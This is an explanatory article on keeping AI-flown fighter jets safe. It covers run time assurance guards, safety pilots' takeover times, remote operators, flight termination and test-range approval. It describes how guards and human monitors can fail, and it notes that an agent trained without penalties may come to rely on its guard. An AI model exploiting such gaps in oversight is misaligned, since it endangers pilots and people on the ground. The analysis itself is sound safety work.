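### A neural network on a simulated X-62A

Molnar and colleagues studied collision avoidance for an X-62A flown by a neural network, but only in simulation. They used a detailed model of the jet that was built from flight-test data and included time delays. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, commanded the throttle, roll rate and load. The jet was heading towards another aircraft, and a filter had to change the network's commands to avoid a collision.

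The filter succeeded, even though its calculations used a much simpler model of the jet than the simulation did. This is encouraging because every guard has to work with a simplified model of the real aircraft. The simulation also stopped whenever the jet exceeded any of many other limits, such as those on load, speed and control surface movement, and the researchers had to tune the filter to prevent this.

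The network's task was to hold a given height, heading and speed in level flight. Unlike dogfighting, this task gave it no incentive to work against the filter or get closer to the other aircraft. The researchers call the simulation a first step and leave flight tests to future work. The two projects have shown a guard on the real X-62A with a human pilot and a guard against collisions on a simulated X-62A with a simple AI, but neither has shown a guard keeping a dogfighting AI away from a real aircraft.

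### If the guard is sound, does the AI need to be?

The attraction of a guard is that it seems to make the AI's quality irrelevant to safety. The argument goes as follows:

1. From every state in the safe set, the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits.
2. The guard always takes over before the aircraft leaves the safe set.
3. An aircraft within its limits can't cause an accident.
4. So the aircraft is safe whatever the AI commands.

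The argument is valid, and it would justify the quick changes of agent on the X-62A. But Hobbs and colleagues write in their tutorial that run time assurance shouldn't replace some confidence in the controller it limits.

Their caution is justified, because the premises are never certain in practice. Suppose a guard fails once in every 1,000 interventions. If an agent needs intervention once in 1,000 hours, the two together fail about once in a million hours. If an agent needs it ten times an hour, the same guard leaves a failure about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

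Lockheed Martin counts 12 Auto GCAS saves on a fleet of more than 600 F-16s, so competent pilots very rarely need the system. An AI that is still in training might need its guard far more often. Training can increase this reliance, because engineers sometimes leave the guard on while an agent trains. If the agent loses no reward when the guard steps in, it has no incentive to stay away from the limits. Engineers can address this by penalising interventions during training and counting them in flight to measure how much the agent relies on the guard.

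The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because a guard enforces only the limits that someone thought to include. Singletary and colleagues learned from the Guardrails flights that the aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly. No limit covered this, and the model behind the guard left out changes in speed. They suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the airflow, which would probably help.

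Civil standards focus on proving that the guard works. The standards organisation ASTM first published its run time assurance guidance, F3269, in 2017, and limited it to unmanned aircraft. The title of the revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer includes that limit. The revision presents run time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance (showing in advance that the complex function itself is correct). According to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*, the guard's components must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. Whether the AI can then have a lower level is decided during certification.

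### How a guard can fail

A guard may act too late if its prediction model is wrong. The dive example assumed a 5 g pull-up in the backup maneuver. If the jet is too slow or too badly damaged to pull more than 4 g, it needs about 830 feet instead of 620 to stop descending after the roll. A calculated margin of 100 feet would then be a shortfall of about 110 feet.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha recognise that the original Simplex design may not work after physical damage, because its simple controller was designed for an intact aircraft. Their version adds a monitor that estimates how far the aircraft's behaviour has departed from the model, and a backup controller that tolerates larger departures. A simpler approach is to assume from the start that the backup is weak. Planning for 4 g when the jet can usually manage 5 g reduces the usable height in this dive by about 210 feet, a small loss on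 a test range. Neither approach covers damage so severe that no backup works, but in that case the AI isn't the cause of the danger.

Bad position data causes a similar error. If a jet's true margin is zero but its data put it 100 feet further from the limit, λ is 0.37 when it should be 1, so the AI still has most of the control. Engineers can subtract the largest likely error from the margin if they know how large that error is. This is manageable for ground avoidance because terrain does not move. It is harder with another aircraft, whose reported position can be wrong by hundreds of feet when the message is half a second old.

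A safeguard is less effective if it uses the same data as the AI, because one fault can then mislead both. In the earlier example, the agent errs in one engagement in 10,000 and the safeguard misses one error in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million engagements. A data fault that occurs once in 100,000 engagements and defeats both would raise the combined rate to about one in 91,000, and would cause nearly all of those failures. Improving the agent or the safeguard would then hardly help, but giving the safeguard a separate sensor would. This is a good reason to want the X-62A's planned radar, even if the AI can fight without it.

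Guards can also conflict. If another jet approaches from the left and a geofence lies to the right, one guard may command a right turn while the other blocks it. Molnar and colleagues combine several limits into one barrier, but they note that the general conditions under which this works are still an open problem. The backup method handles conflicts better. It requires a single manoeuvre that satisfies every limit along its whole path, so the guard acts while such a manoeuvre still exists. However, this makes the safe set smaller, and an opponent's unexpected move can still leave no safe manoeuvre. Engineers should therefore rank the limits beforehand, because crossing a geofence on an empty test range is much better than a collision.

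All these remedies make the guard act earlier, which leads to needless interventions. Guardrails already became active relatively far from the minimum height, and its designers count that as a weakness. For two aircraft the cost can be enormous. Molnar and colleagues' basic barrier for collision avoidance is, in effect,

h = distance − buffer − closing speed / γ

With their settings, a buffer of about 100 feet and γ = 0.1 per second, a head-on pass at 1,760 feet per second gives a negative h at any distance below 17,700 feet. The filter would stop nearly every nose-to-nose engagement more than three miles out, including passes that would have missed by a safe distance. Raising γ to 1 lowers the threshold to about 1,900 feet, but at that distance the jet would have to reduce its closing speed at 55 g to stay in the safe set, which is impossible.

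The mistake is treating closing speed itself as the danger. A guard that compares predicted escape paths, as Auto ACAS does, can allow a fast pass that will miss and intervene only to prevent a collision. This answers the objection convincingly when two aircraft cooperate over a good data link. Without the link, the guard has to allow for everything the other pilot might do, which makes it overcautious again.

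The hardest case for the X-62A's guard is a trip close to another aircraft. Suppose the AI is on a collision course and starts a 5 g turn 2.5 seconds before the pass. The full turn would move the jet about 500 feet sideways, enough to clear the bubble. One second into the turn, a safety trip disconnects the AI because the load is too high, and the recovery rolls the wings level. The jet keeps the sideways speed it has gained but gains no more, so it moves only about 320 feet. The trip protects the airframe, but the two aircraft pass about 180 feet closer than they would have if the turn had continued.

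Engineers could let the jet exceed a cautious load limit when the alternative is a collision. They could also replace the standard recovery with one that continues to turn away, but the trips would then need data on the other aircraft's position, which would turn a simple, well-proven system into a complicated new one. A simpler solution is to keep trips out of the last few seconds before a possible collision. If the AI has to break off a head-on attack at 9,000 feet, as the training rules require, a trip at that moment still leaves the safety pilot about five seconds to take over and turn.

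## The safety pilot, and flying without one

Five seconds gives a pilot who has only been watching little time to take over. A safety pilot has to let the experimental controller fly, even when it flies oddly, but still take over before it causes an accident. On the X-62A, the safety pilot's switch works independently of the AI, so a faulty agent can't block a takeover. FlightGlobal reports that the jet never flies under AI control without a safety pilot, and mentions two safety pilots in the first dogfights against a crewed F-16. If both were in the X-62A, then only one person, instead of two, could take over when Kendall sat in the front seat the following May.

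### Notice, decide, disconnect, recover

To take over from the AI, the safety pilot must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, disconnect the AI and fly the aircraft out of danger. The FAA gives times for similar steps in Advisory Circular 90-48, its guidance to pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. It allows 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1 second to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4 to decide which way to turn, 0.4 to move the controls and 2 for the aircraft to respond. Two jets closing head-on at 1,760 feet per second would cover more than four miles between them in those 12.5 seconds.

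A safety pilot should be much faster, because they already know where the other jet is and have agreed beforehand what to do. The Air Force hasn't published takeover times for the X-62A, so the last column below is an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one:

| Step | FAA figure | Briefed safety pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | 6.1 s | 1.0 s |
| Decide | 4.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Disconnect or move the controls | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
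| Recover | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Total | 12.5 s | 4.8 s |

The recovery takes longer in the last column because it includes rolling and then moving 500 feet sideways at 5 g, whereas the FAA figure covers only the start of the response. If the agent fails to break off a head-on attack at 9,000 feet, the jets will meet 5.1 seconds later, so the safety pilot avoids a collision with 0.3 seconds to spare.

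Research on automated cars gives some idea of how realistic this is. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. The first three steps in the last column add up to 1.8 seconds. If they took 2.7 seconds instead, the total would be 5.7 seconds and the takeover would come too late. A safety pilot is more attentive than many of those drivers, some of whom were busy with another task. But the drivers usually had an alarm to prompt them, and a safety pilot may have none when an agent misses its turn.

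To allow for 5.7 seconds, the safety pilot would have to start the takeover at about 10,000 feet, before the agent had broken any rule. A test team can solve this by making the agent break off earlier, say at 12,000 feet, and having the pilot disconnect it if it hasn't turned by 11,000. But the flights then test less of the close combat they were meant to test.

### What the pilot can catch

A safety pilot is good at catching errors that develop slowly. For example, an agent flying at 550 mph takes 33 seconds to reach the edge of its airspace from five miles away. The pilot can also stop an agent that chases the wrong target, keeps descending or behaves strangely at the start of a fight, and can refuse to start the agent.

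No pilot, however alert, can correct a wrong turn made in the last two or three seconds before a close pass, or make a takeover that depends on guessing what the agent is about to do. An agent pointing its nose at the other jet may be about to turn away or about to hit it, and for a while the pilot can't tell which. Waiting to be certain would leave the pilot too little time to act, but disconnecting the agent at every alarming moment would ruin the test. If one engagement in 10,000 is really dangerous and the pilot also stops 1% of the harmless ones, there will be about 100 needless takeovers for every necessary one.

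The best-known fact about the 2023 dogfights is that no safety pilot had to disconnect the AI. This is good evidence that the agents usually behaved in a way experienced pilots found acceptable. But it can't show that dangerous errors are rare, because even 100 engagements without a takeover would be compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 3%.

The dogfights also don't show that a takeover would have worked, because no safety pilot had to attempt one. The test team could measure this separately by planting errors in an agent and having it fight a simulated opponent, without telling the safety pilot which fights contained errors. A few dozen trials would produce real takeover times, and a failed takeover would harm no one.

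### Attention, trust and g

People are poor at watching for rare events. Mackworth showed in 1948 that observers looking for occasional double jumps of a clock pointer began missing more of them within half an hour. This kind of fatigue is probably a bigger problem on long flights than in mock dogfights, which last only a few minutes.

Trust in the automation may matter more. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught 82% of the faults it missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. This is a good argument for giving the safety pilot no other tasks,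 such as filling in test cards or talking to the passenger.

Because of this effect, a better agent doesn't always make a flight safer. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one engagement in 1,000 and the pilot misses 5% of such errors, one error gets through in every 20,000 engagements. If a year later the agent errs half as often, but the pilot has relaxed and misses 20%, one gets through in every 10,000. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) described AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine, and a test team should start to worry about this effect when flights become routine. Building pilots' trust in the AI was also one of Air Combat Evolution's major aims, which makes sense for future combat pilots but not for safety pilots, who should stay suspicious.

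An AI can also make the safety pilot black out by starting a high-g turn without warning. Pilots tense their muscles before a hard turn to keep blood in their heads, and they know when to do it if they are flying the aircraft themselves. A pilot who blacks out is typically unconscious for around 12 seconds and then confused for about as long again. During that time the agent keeps flying with nobody able to stop it, and a jet at 550 mph covers nearly four miles.

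Even a conscious pilot may take over badly. In a long, steady turn the inner ear stops sensing the rotation, and when the turn ends it signals a turn the other way. A pilot who has just been through a series of rolls while looking over one shoulder at the opponent may therefore start the recovery in the wrong direction. The X-62A's safety trips help by stabilising the aircraft before handing it over, but a pilot who uses the switch needs to know the aircraft's attitude.

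### The VENOM F-16s

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), the programme that followed the X-62A's dogfights, still has a pilot on board, and its aircraft are much closer to the ones in service. It is a project at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to turn six F-16s into test aircraft for AI agents (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). Pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that everything worked, and an agent first took control in July (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). On the first AI flight, a test pilot took off, gave control to the agent and later took it back to land, Aerospace America reports.

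According to DARPA, the kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit also adds an automatic throttle so that the agent can control thrust. In Lockheed Martin's *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing*, an Air Force officer says the pilot will be able "to start and stop specific algorithms", which suggests finer control than an on/off switch.

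It's less clear what automatic limits these jets have in place of the X-62A's safety trips. Before the flights began, according to King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, engineers planned to use an F-16 simulator to confirm that no command from the agent could "break the aircraft or pilot" or take the jet outside its permitted range of flight. They also planned to study how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can tolerate. The standard F-16 flight computer already limits g and the angle between the wing and the airflow, and those limits presumably still apply because the kit doesn't change the core software.

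That would be a reasonable replacement for part of the trip system, and thousands of pilots have already flown with it. But a standard F-16 can pull 9 g, which could injure a pilot who wasn't expecting the turn, even if the wings are protected. Neither King nor DARPA mentions a limit on distance to other aircraft, or a function that steadies the jet before the pilot takes back control. If there is no such function, a VENOM pilot has more to do in a takeover than an X-62A pilot does after a trip.

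The planned tests will also be harder to supervise. James Valpiani, then DARPA's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the agents would start with dogfighting, move on to fights at longer range, and then go from two against two to four against four. Only one pair of aircraft can collide in a one-against-one fight, but a four-against-four fight has 28 possible pairs, and each safety pilot has seven other jets to track. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* confirms that multi-aircraft flights are the next stage.

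Valpiani also said that the agents would have to rely on the same sensors as any other F-16, instead of the "perfect" information they had on the X-62A. At close range, the safety pilot can check the agent's information by looking out of the window. Beyond visual range, the pilot has mostly the same radar and data link as the agent, so one sensor fault could mislead both.

Longer distances give the safety pilot more time. Saab's *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025) describes three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred for long-range missile shots and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. A pilot stayed on board and could take over. Two jets that start 30 miles apart and close at 1,760 feet per second take 90 seconds to meet,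 more than seven times the FAA's 12.5 seconds. The safety pilot's job was easier on the Gripen flights than in the X-62A's dogfights, but the Gripen flights are probably closer to how air forces would use such an agent.

### Drones beside crewed fighters

The uncrewed jets in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme are meant to fly with a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. The two designs in the programme's first round are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

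In an earlier test, Kratos' XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small uncrewed jet, flew autonomously while an F-22 and an F-35 "formed up off the wings", according to the company's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) Test Enables Formation Flight with Fifth-Generation Fighters*. This is a sensible way to begin because the drone only has to fly steadily and the human pilots decide how close to go.

Such flights became much more common in 2026. In February, an F-22 and an autonomous MQ-20 coordinated a mission over a data link (General Atomics, *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, 2026). Boeing's MQ-28A flew with an F-15EX near Guam (Kadidal, *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX*, 2026). The YFQ-44A flew beside crewed fighters in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (AIN, *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*, 2026) and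 has also flown with F-35s (Newdick, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, 2026). A prototype of General Atomics' design flew in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E to prepare for crewed jets to control it (D'Urso, The Aviationist, September 2026).

In early October an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). A month later Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the programme's drones had flown in formation using Shield AI's software and carried out long-range combat tactics.

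None of these announcements gives the distance between the aircraft. MiGFlug's *An Eagle and a Ghost Fly Together* (2026) notes that Pacific Air Forces won't discuss "specific flight operations or tactical integration details" of the Guam flight, so it isn't even clear whether the F-15EX crew commanded the drone or just flew near it. Photographs of neat formations are weak evidence of safety, because nothing they show required the drone to handle a surprise.

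The distance matters because the crewed fighter's pilot may be the only person who can react in time, and controls only one of the two aircraft. Suppose a drone flying alongside rolls towards the fighter for half a second and then turns at 5 g. The pilot reacts one second after the roll begins and pulls up at 5 g, which lifts the fighter 100 feet in another 1.25 seconds. In the same 2.25 seconds, the drone moves about 250 feet sideways. The pilot can escape if the aircraft start 500 feet apart, but at 100 feet would have to see the drone coming sooner. This assumes the drone stays at the same altitude.

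### A crash with no AI to blame

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix.

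Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that one layer of software, the autopilot, handles the basics of flying, while a separate "AI pilot" above it chooses manoeuvres based on directions from a human. The autopilot failed, and it is the layer that would keep the aircraft flying if someone switched off the AI pilot. Switching off the AI pilot on the X-62A leaves a human pilot flying a proven F-16, but on a new drone it may leave software that is barely more proven than the AI pilot.

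General Atomics president David Alexander told Aviation Week that the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on nearly 700,000 sorties, while the new one, designed for hard manoeuvring, had "only got like 43 flights" (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The standard autopilot's hours provided very little evidence about the new one, which had to handle different limits, speeds and loads.

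Breaking Defense reports that Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich saw the response to the crash as support for accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk". That position is fair when a prototype takes off alone over a desert, but much less convincing when the same prototype flies beside an F-35, because the F-35's pilot then bears part of the risk.

### What stands in for the pilot

A remote operator is the most obvious replacement. The Air Force says in Air Force Test Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". An operator can command the aircraft without flying it with a stick. The YFQ-44A's ground crew used a rugged laptop to load the mission plan, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight, according to Inside Unmanned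 Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. An operator working this way can call off a mission or send the drone elsewhere, but is poorly placed to stop a wrong turn.

Operating the aircraft from a distance adds a delay. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 22,000 miles up, a picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the reply takes as long again. Two jets meeting head-on close by about 840 feet in that half second, not counting the time the operator needs to think. A direct radio link avoids most of this delay. Putting the operator in a nearby fighter does too, but the fighter's pilot then has two aircraft to manage. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers did worst in this situation, when they had other work to do and the system seemed dependable.

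The drone also needs a plan for when the link fails. Typically it carries on for a set time, climbs or descends to an agreed height, flies to a waiting point and returns to land if the link stays down. The set time is difficult to choose because a drone that waits ten seconds at 550 mph flies a mile and a half on its last instructions, but one that reacts to every half-second dropout will keep leaving the formation. Automatic return could turn the drone across the path of the fighter beside it, so the plan should start with a move away from the fighter, and the fighter's pilot should know the plan before take-off. If the data link also supplies the fighter's position, the drone has to make this move without current data on where the fighter is.

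Flight termination is the last resort. A separate receiver on the aircraft, with its own power supply, ends the flight when it receives a coded radio command, for example by cutting the engine, locking the controls so that the aircraft falls, or releasing a parachute. Some systems also end the flight automatically if they lose the signal for too long. US test ranges set a design goal of 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence for these systems. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, so engineers also rely on duplicated parts and component tests.

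Termination mainly protects people on the ground. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft that loses all lift at 20,000 feet while flying level at 550 mph falls for about 35 seconds and lands up to five and a half miles ahead. It falls only 145 feet in the first three seconds, so a fighter pilot 500 feet away would gain almost no protection and would be next to an uncontrolled aircraft. Near crewed aircraft, termination makes sense only after the other jets have moved clear. The announcements of the 2026 formation flights don't say whether the drones carried a termination system.

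### Does the evidence carry over?

Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents tested on the VENOM jets would eventually pass to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. A year of safe flight without the safety pilot intervening would not by itself show that the pilot was unnecessary or that the agent can fly an uncrewed aircraft.

Some of the evidence from the F-16 would carry over to the drone. If the agent reliably breaks off head-on attacks and passes on the correct side in an F-16, it has probably learned something useful about avoiding other aircraft. Tests on the real F-16 sensors would also help if the drone has similar ones. But the drone turns, accelerates and slows down differently, so engineers would have to retrain the agent or at least test it again with the new flight software beneath it.

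The safety pilot also does more than disconnect the AI. On the first VENOM flight, the pilot handled the take-off and landing and chose when the agent flew. A perfect year of such flights would provide no evidence about uncrewed take-offs, and the YFQ-42A crashed just after take-off. It also would not show what happens when the agent meets a situation in which the pilot would normally not have engaged it. Engineers would need separate evidence for each of these tasks from the systems that take them over.

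When a safety pilot has taken over, engineers can estimate what would have happened otherwise by replaying the encounter in a simulator with the agent left in control. Suppose 1,000 mock engagements include four takeovers and no collisions, and one of the four replays ends in a collision. The observed collision rate with a safety pilot aboard is zero in 1,000, but the best estimate for the agent alone is one in 1,000. That estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and its assumptions about what the other pilot would have done, but it is far better than counting a successful rescue as a success for the agent.

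On a first flight beside a crewed fighter, the drone should therefore stay far enough away that the fighter's pilot could evade it without help. Under the assumptions above, escape is barely possible at 250 feet, and that distance leaves no margin for a slow reaction or for a drone that climbs as it turns. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported plans to fly the drones with crewed aircraft in Exercise Emerald Flag. A pilot there may have several drones to avoid, and turning away from one may lead towards another.

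## Test ranges and flight-test procedure

A test team can't rule out surprises, so it tries to fly where they would hurt few people. A test range is an area of land or sea, with the airspace above it, that the military controls for testing. AI flew the X-62A at Edwards, in California's Mojave Desert, under the R-2508 military airspace complex, which covers about 20,000 square miles. The VENOM F-16s fly from Eglin, whose range covers roughly 700 square miles of land in Florida and a far larger area over the Gulf.

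### What a range adds

Civil pilots need permission to enter restricted airspace while the military is using it, so an airliner is very unlikely to enter a dogfight. Edwards has its own restricted block, R-2515, directly overhead. Light aircraft may still cross some outer parts of R-2508, and other military crews also use it, so nobody can assume it is empty. A radar unit called SPORT tracks the traffic. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) says SPORT also coordinates any special arrangements that safety reviewers have set for a test.

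A test aircraft can radio its measurements to a control room, which is known as telemetry. Throughout the flight, engineers must watch the measurements that matter to flight safety. They must also watch those that matter only to a particular test point while the crew flies it. If any of these measurements is missing, the test generally doesn't go ahead. If engineers lose a measurement they want only for later analysis, the test normally pauses while they decide whether to continue.

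Control room staff can refuse to clear the next engagement, so they're good at catching gradual problems, such as an agent that flies each pass a little closer than the last. They're too slow to correct a pass that has already gone wrong. If an engineer takes two seconds to notice the error and one second to call it out, two jets closing at 1,760 feet per second will be a mile closer together.

### Participants and outsiders

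The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) distinguishes the general public, whose exposure is involuntary, from mission-essential personnel, who accept the risk voluntarily. On Kendall's flight, the people who accepted the risk included Kendall, the safety pilot and the pilot of the opposing F-16. A driver on a desert road was a member of the general public. Crews doing other work in the same airspace fall between the two groups, because they know that a range is hazardous but may not have been briefed on this test.

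Earlier editions of the standard limited the chance of death or serious injury per mission to one in a million for any one member of the public and one in 100,000 for any one participant. They also limited the expected number of casualties per mission to 0.0001 among the public and 0.0003 among participants.

Testing over a desert makes these limits much easier to meet. As an invented example, suppose a jet has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing on a given flight, and a crash would hurt everyone in an area of 0.01 square miles, or about six acres. Over desert with one person per square mile, the expected number of casualties on the ground is 0.000001 per flight, a hundredth of the limit for the public. Over a city with 8,000 people per square mile, it is 0.008, or 80 times the limit. The location doesn't change the risk to the pilot of the other F-16.

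None of these limits applies to that pilot, because the standard covers rockets, missiles, artillery, space launches and re-entry, but not aviation. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) covers uncrewed aircraft separately and is meant to help a commander decide whether a vehicle is "safe to fly on my range". For two crewed fighters, the nearest thing to a numerical limit is in the Air Force's test-safety rules, where the rank of the officer who must approve a test depends on the chance of a fatal accident.

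Someone also has to accept the risk on behalf of the public. At Edwards, the commander of the 412th Test Wing accepts that risk for the airspace the wing controls, according to Demsher. If an Edwards unit runs the test and the aircraft leaves that airspace, the officer who approved the test accepts the risk instead.

The opposing pilot personally accepts the risk, but that acceptance is only as informed as the briefing. A test team can brief the pilot on the minimum distances, the safety trips and the calls that end a fight, but not on what the agent will do in a position that nobody has tested. The pilot is therefore agreeing to rely on the protections around the agent.

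### A new agent's route to the aircraft

Suppose a developer wants to fly a new agent that turns harder near its target. The agent must first meet an entry standard in simulation, such as Shield AI's 90% of fights. Engineers then run it on the same type of computer the aircraft uses, connected to a simulator, which can expose faults that ordinary simulation misses. For example, an agent trained to send 50 commands a second might take 30 milliseconds to compute each one on that computer, so it could send only 33. Tests on the parked aircraft can then show that a command to roll left moves the control surfaces the correct way and that the safety pilot's switch disconnects the agent.

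The team writes a test plan, which describes the manoeuvres and their purpose, and a safety plan, which lists the test's hazards and the rules for controlling them. Demsher advises stating in each rule who acts and when, and avoiding phrases like "if able". For an AI agent, a good rule might be: "If the agent has not begun to turn away by 11,000 feet in a head-on attack, the safety pilot shall disconnect it."

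Technical reviewers check whether the test would produce useful data, because a test that wouldn't isn't worth any risk. A safety review board then examines the hazards. Under the Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022), board members must not have developed the safety plan or have a stake, including a reputational one, in the test's success. The chair must be a government employee whom the test unit doesn't control. The officer who will approve the test should normally stay away from the meeting to avoid influencing the board.

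The test unit proposes a risk level, and the board confirms or changes it. The level describes the risk that remains after all precautions, and it determines who can approve the test:

| Risk level | Meaning | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Equivalent to routine operations | Squadron commander |
| Low | Little or no greater than normal operations | Squadron commander |
| Medium | Greater than normal | Group commander |
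| High | Significant, even after precautions | Commander of the Air Force Test Center |

The Test Center's commander can delegate high-risk approvals in writing to the commander of a test wing, which contains several groups, each made up of several squadrons. Eglin follows the same policy, and 96th Test Wing (2020) records that low-risk approval there moved down from group to squadron commanders. The commandant of the Test Pilot School approves its student projects.

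Approval requires a positive decision, normally a signature, so a lack of objection doesn't count. If board members disagree, the chair decides, and the approving officer sees the disagreement. A unit's new commander takes over every risk that earlier commanders accepted, and the unit has to report those risks to the new commander.

On the day of the test, the crew flies from test cards, which set out each manoeuvre step by step. The team must brief the hazards, the precautions and the conditions for going ahead. After landing, engineers compare the flight data with the simulation, and the developer may then retrain the agent.

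Retraining is the hardest step to fit into these rules. The policy treats a change as major if it goes beyond what the board reviewed, for instance by introducing a new hazard, and a major change needs another safety review and approval. It has no special category for a retrained neural network. If every retraining counted as a major change, no team could fly an updated agent within hours, something the Air Force Research Laboratory said it could do in December 2022.

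Test teams often fly under operating limits that a contractor may revise after approval. Demsher recommends that the safety plan specify which revisions would need a new review, and that reviewers judge the risk using the least cautious version of the limits. For AI, reviewers would approve a class of agents, such as any agent that passes named tests and stays within named command limits, and assume the worst agent in that class. This is a good solution as long as reviewers consider the worst agent rather than the one they saw behave well in the simulator.

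### One new danger at a time

Flight testers approach a dangerous condition in steps, a practice they call build-up. Each step should add only one new danger, so that if something goes wrong, the team knows the cause and still has its other protections.

The X-62A's flights increased the risk in stages. In December 2022, the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents, so an agent that misjudged the aircraft's response could not collide with an opponent. Kohler reported that against the crewed F-16 in 2023, the agents defended before they attacked. This order makes sense because a defending agent tries to get away and the human attacker decides how close to come, while an attacking agent controls much of the closing itself. The nose-to-nose passes came last and left far less time to correct a mistake.

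The published accounts don't describe any steps between the 2,000 feet of those passes and the 1,000 feet of Kendall's flight, though there may have been several. Halving the distance cuts the time an aircraft in a steady turn needs to cross it by about 30%.

Build-up works best when trouble grows gradually. As an aircraft flies faster, vibrations in its wings usually die away more slowly before they become dangerous, so engineers can watch the trend and stop in time. A learned agent may give no such warning. Suppose the team plans passes at 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 feet from a target, and the agent flies them at 4,050, 3,040 and 2,030. On that trend, it would fly a planned 1,000-foot pass at about 1,020 feet. But if the agent chooses among several specialised policies, as the runner-up in the AlphaDogfight Trials did, it might switch to its gun-attack policy at 1,200 feet and fly straight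 at the target, which the team could not have predicted from the earlier passes.

The Air Force Test Center recognises part of this problem and advises that a test may need finer steps when predictions are missing or doubtful. Finer steps help only if one of them lands near the switch. Searching for the switch in simulation beforehand would be cheaper and much safer.

Retraining also undermines build-up. If one version flies the defensive manoeuvres and its successor flies the head-on passes, no single agent has completed all the steps. A team could require each new version to repeat a short build-up, with one defensive engagement, one attack and one wide head-on pass before anything closer. But three versions shared the ten or a dozen situations on Kendall's flight, so repeating the build-up for each would have used up nine of them.

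### What stops a test

Besides the pilots' radio calls, certain unexpected events defined by the Air Force Test Center put a test on hold. They include damage to the aircraft, exceeding a safety limit, a precaution that fails to prevent a hazard, a hazard that occurs more often than expected or for reasons the team doesn't understand, and results worse than simulation predicted. The team must consult an independent safety officer. Unrelated test points may continue if the team and the safety officer agree, but only the approving officer or someone more senior can restart the suspended ones.

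The condition about simulation is hard to apply to AI, because an agent may well fly a little differently than in simulation, as DARPA's agents did. The team would never finish if it stopped the test for every difference, but a team that gets used to differences may dismiss one that matters. The best protection is to set the threshold before the flight. For example, the team could decide to stop if the agent passes 200 feet closer to another aircraft than it did in simulation under the same conditions, even if it hasn't broken a rule.

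A safety pilot's takeover may also belong on this list. If the team had planned for the error and the takeover worked, they could reasonably treat it as a normal precaution and only report it to the safety office. A second takeover for the same reason should stop the test, because the team's estimate of how often the agent errs is then probably wrong.

### How a dogfight can be "low risk"

In an interview with The Air Current, William Gray described the agents as "completely unproven robots" but called every AI flight test "low risk", or no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The rating applies to the whole test arrangement after all precautions, so it is not evidence that the agent itself is safe.

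The rating is right only if three conditions hold. The safety trips must keep the agent from damaging the jet, the fight must be one that F-16 pilots fly routinely under the training rules, and someone or something must correct the agent's mistakes near the other aircraft in time. The first two conditions seem well supported, because the trips have worked since the 1990s and human pilots practise these manoeuvres at distances down to 500 feet.

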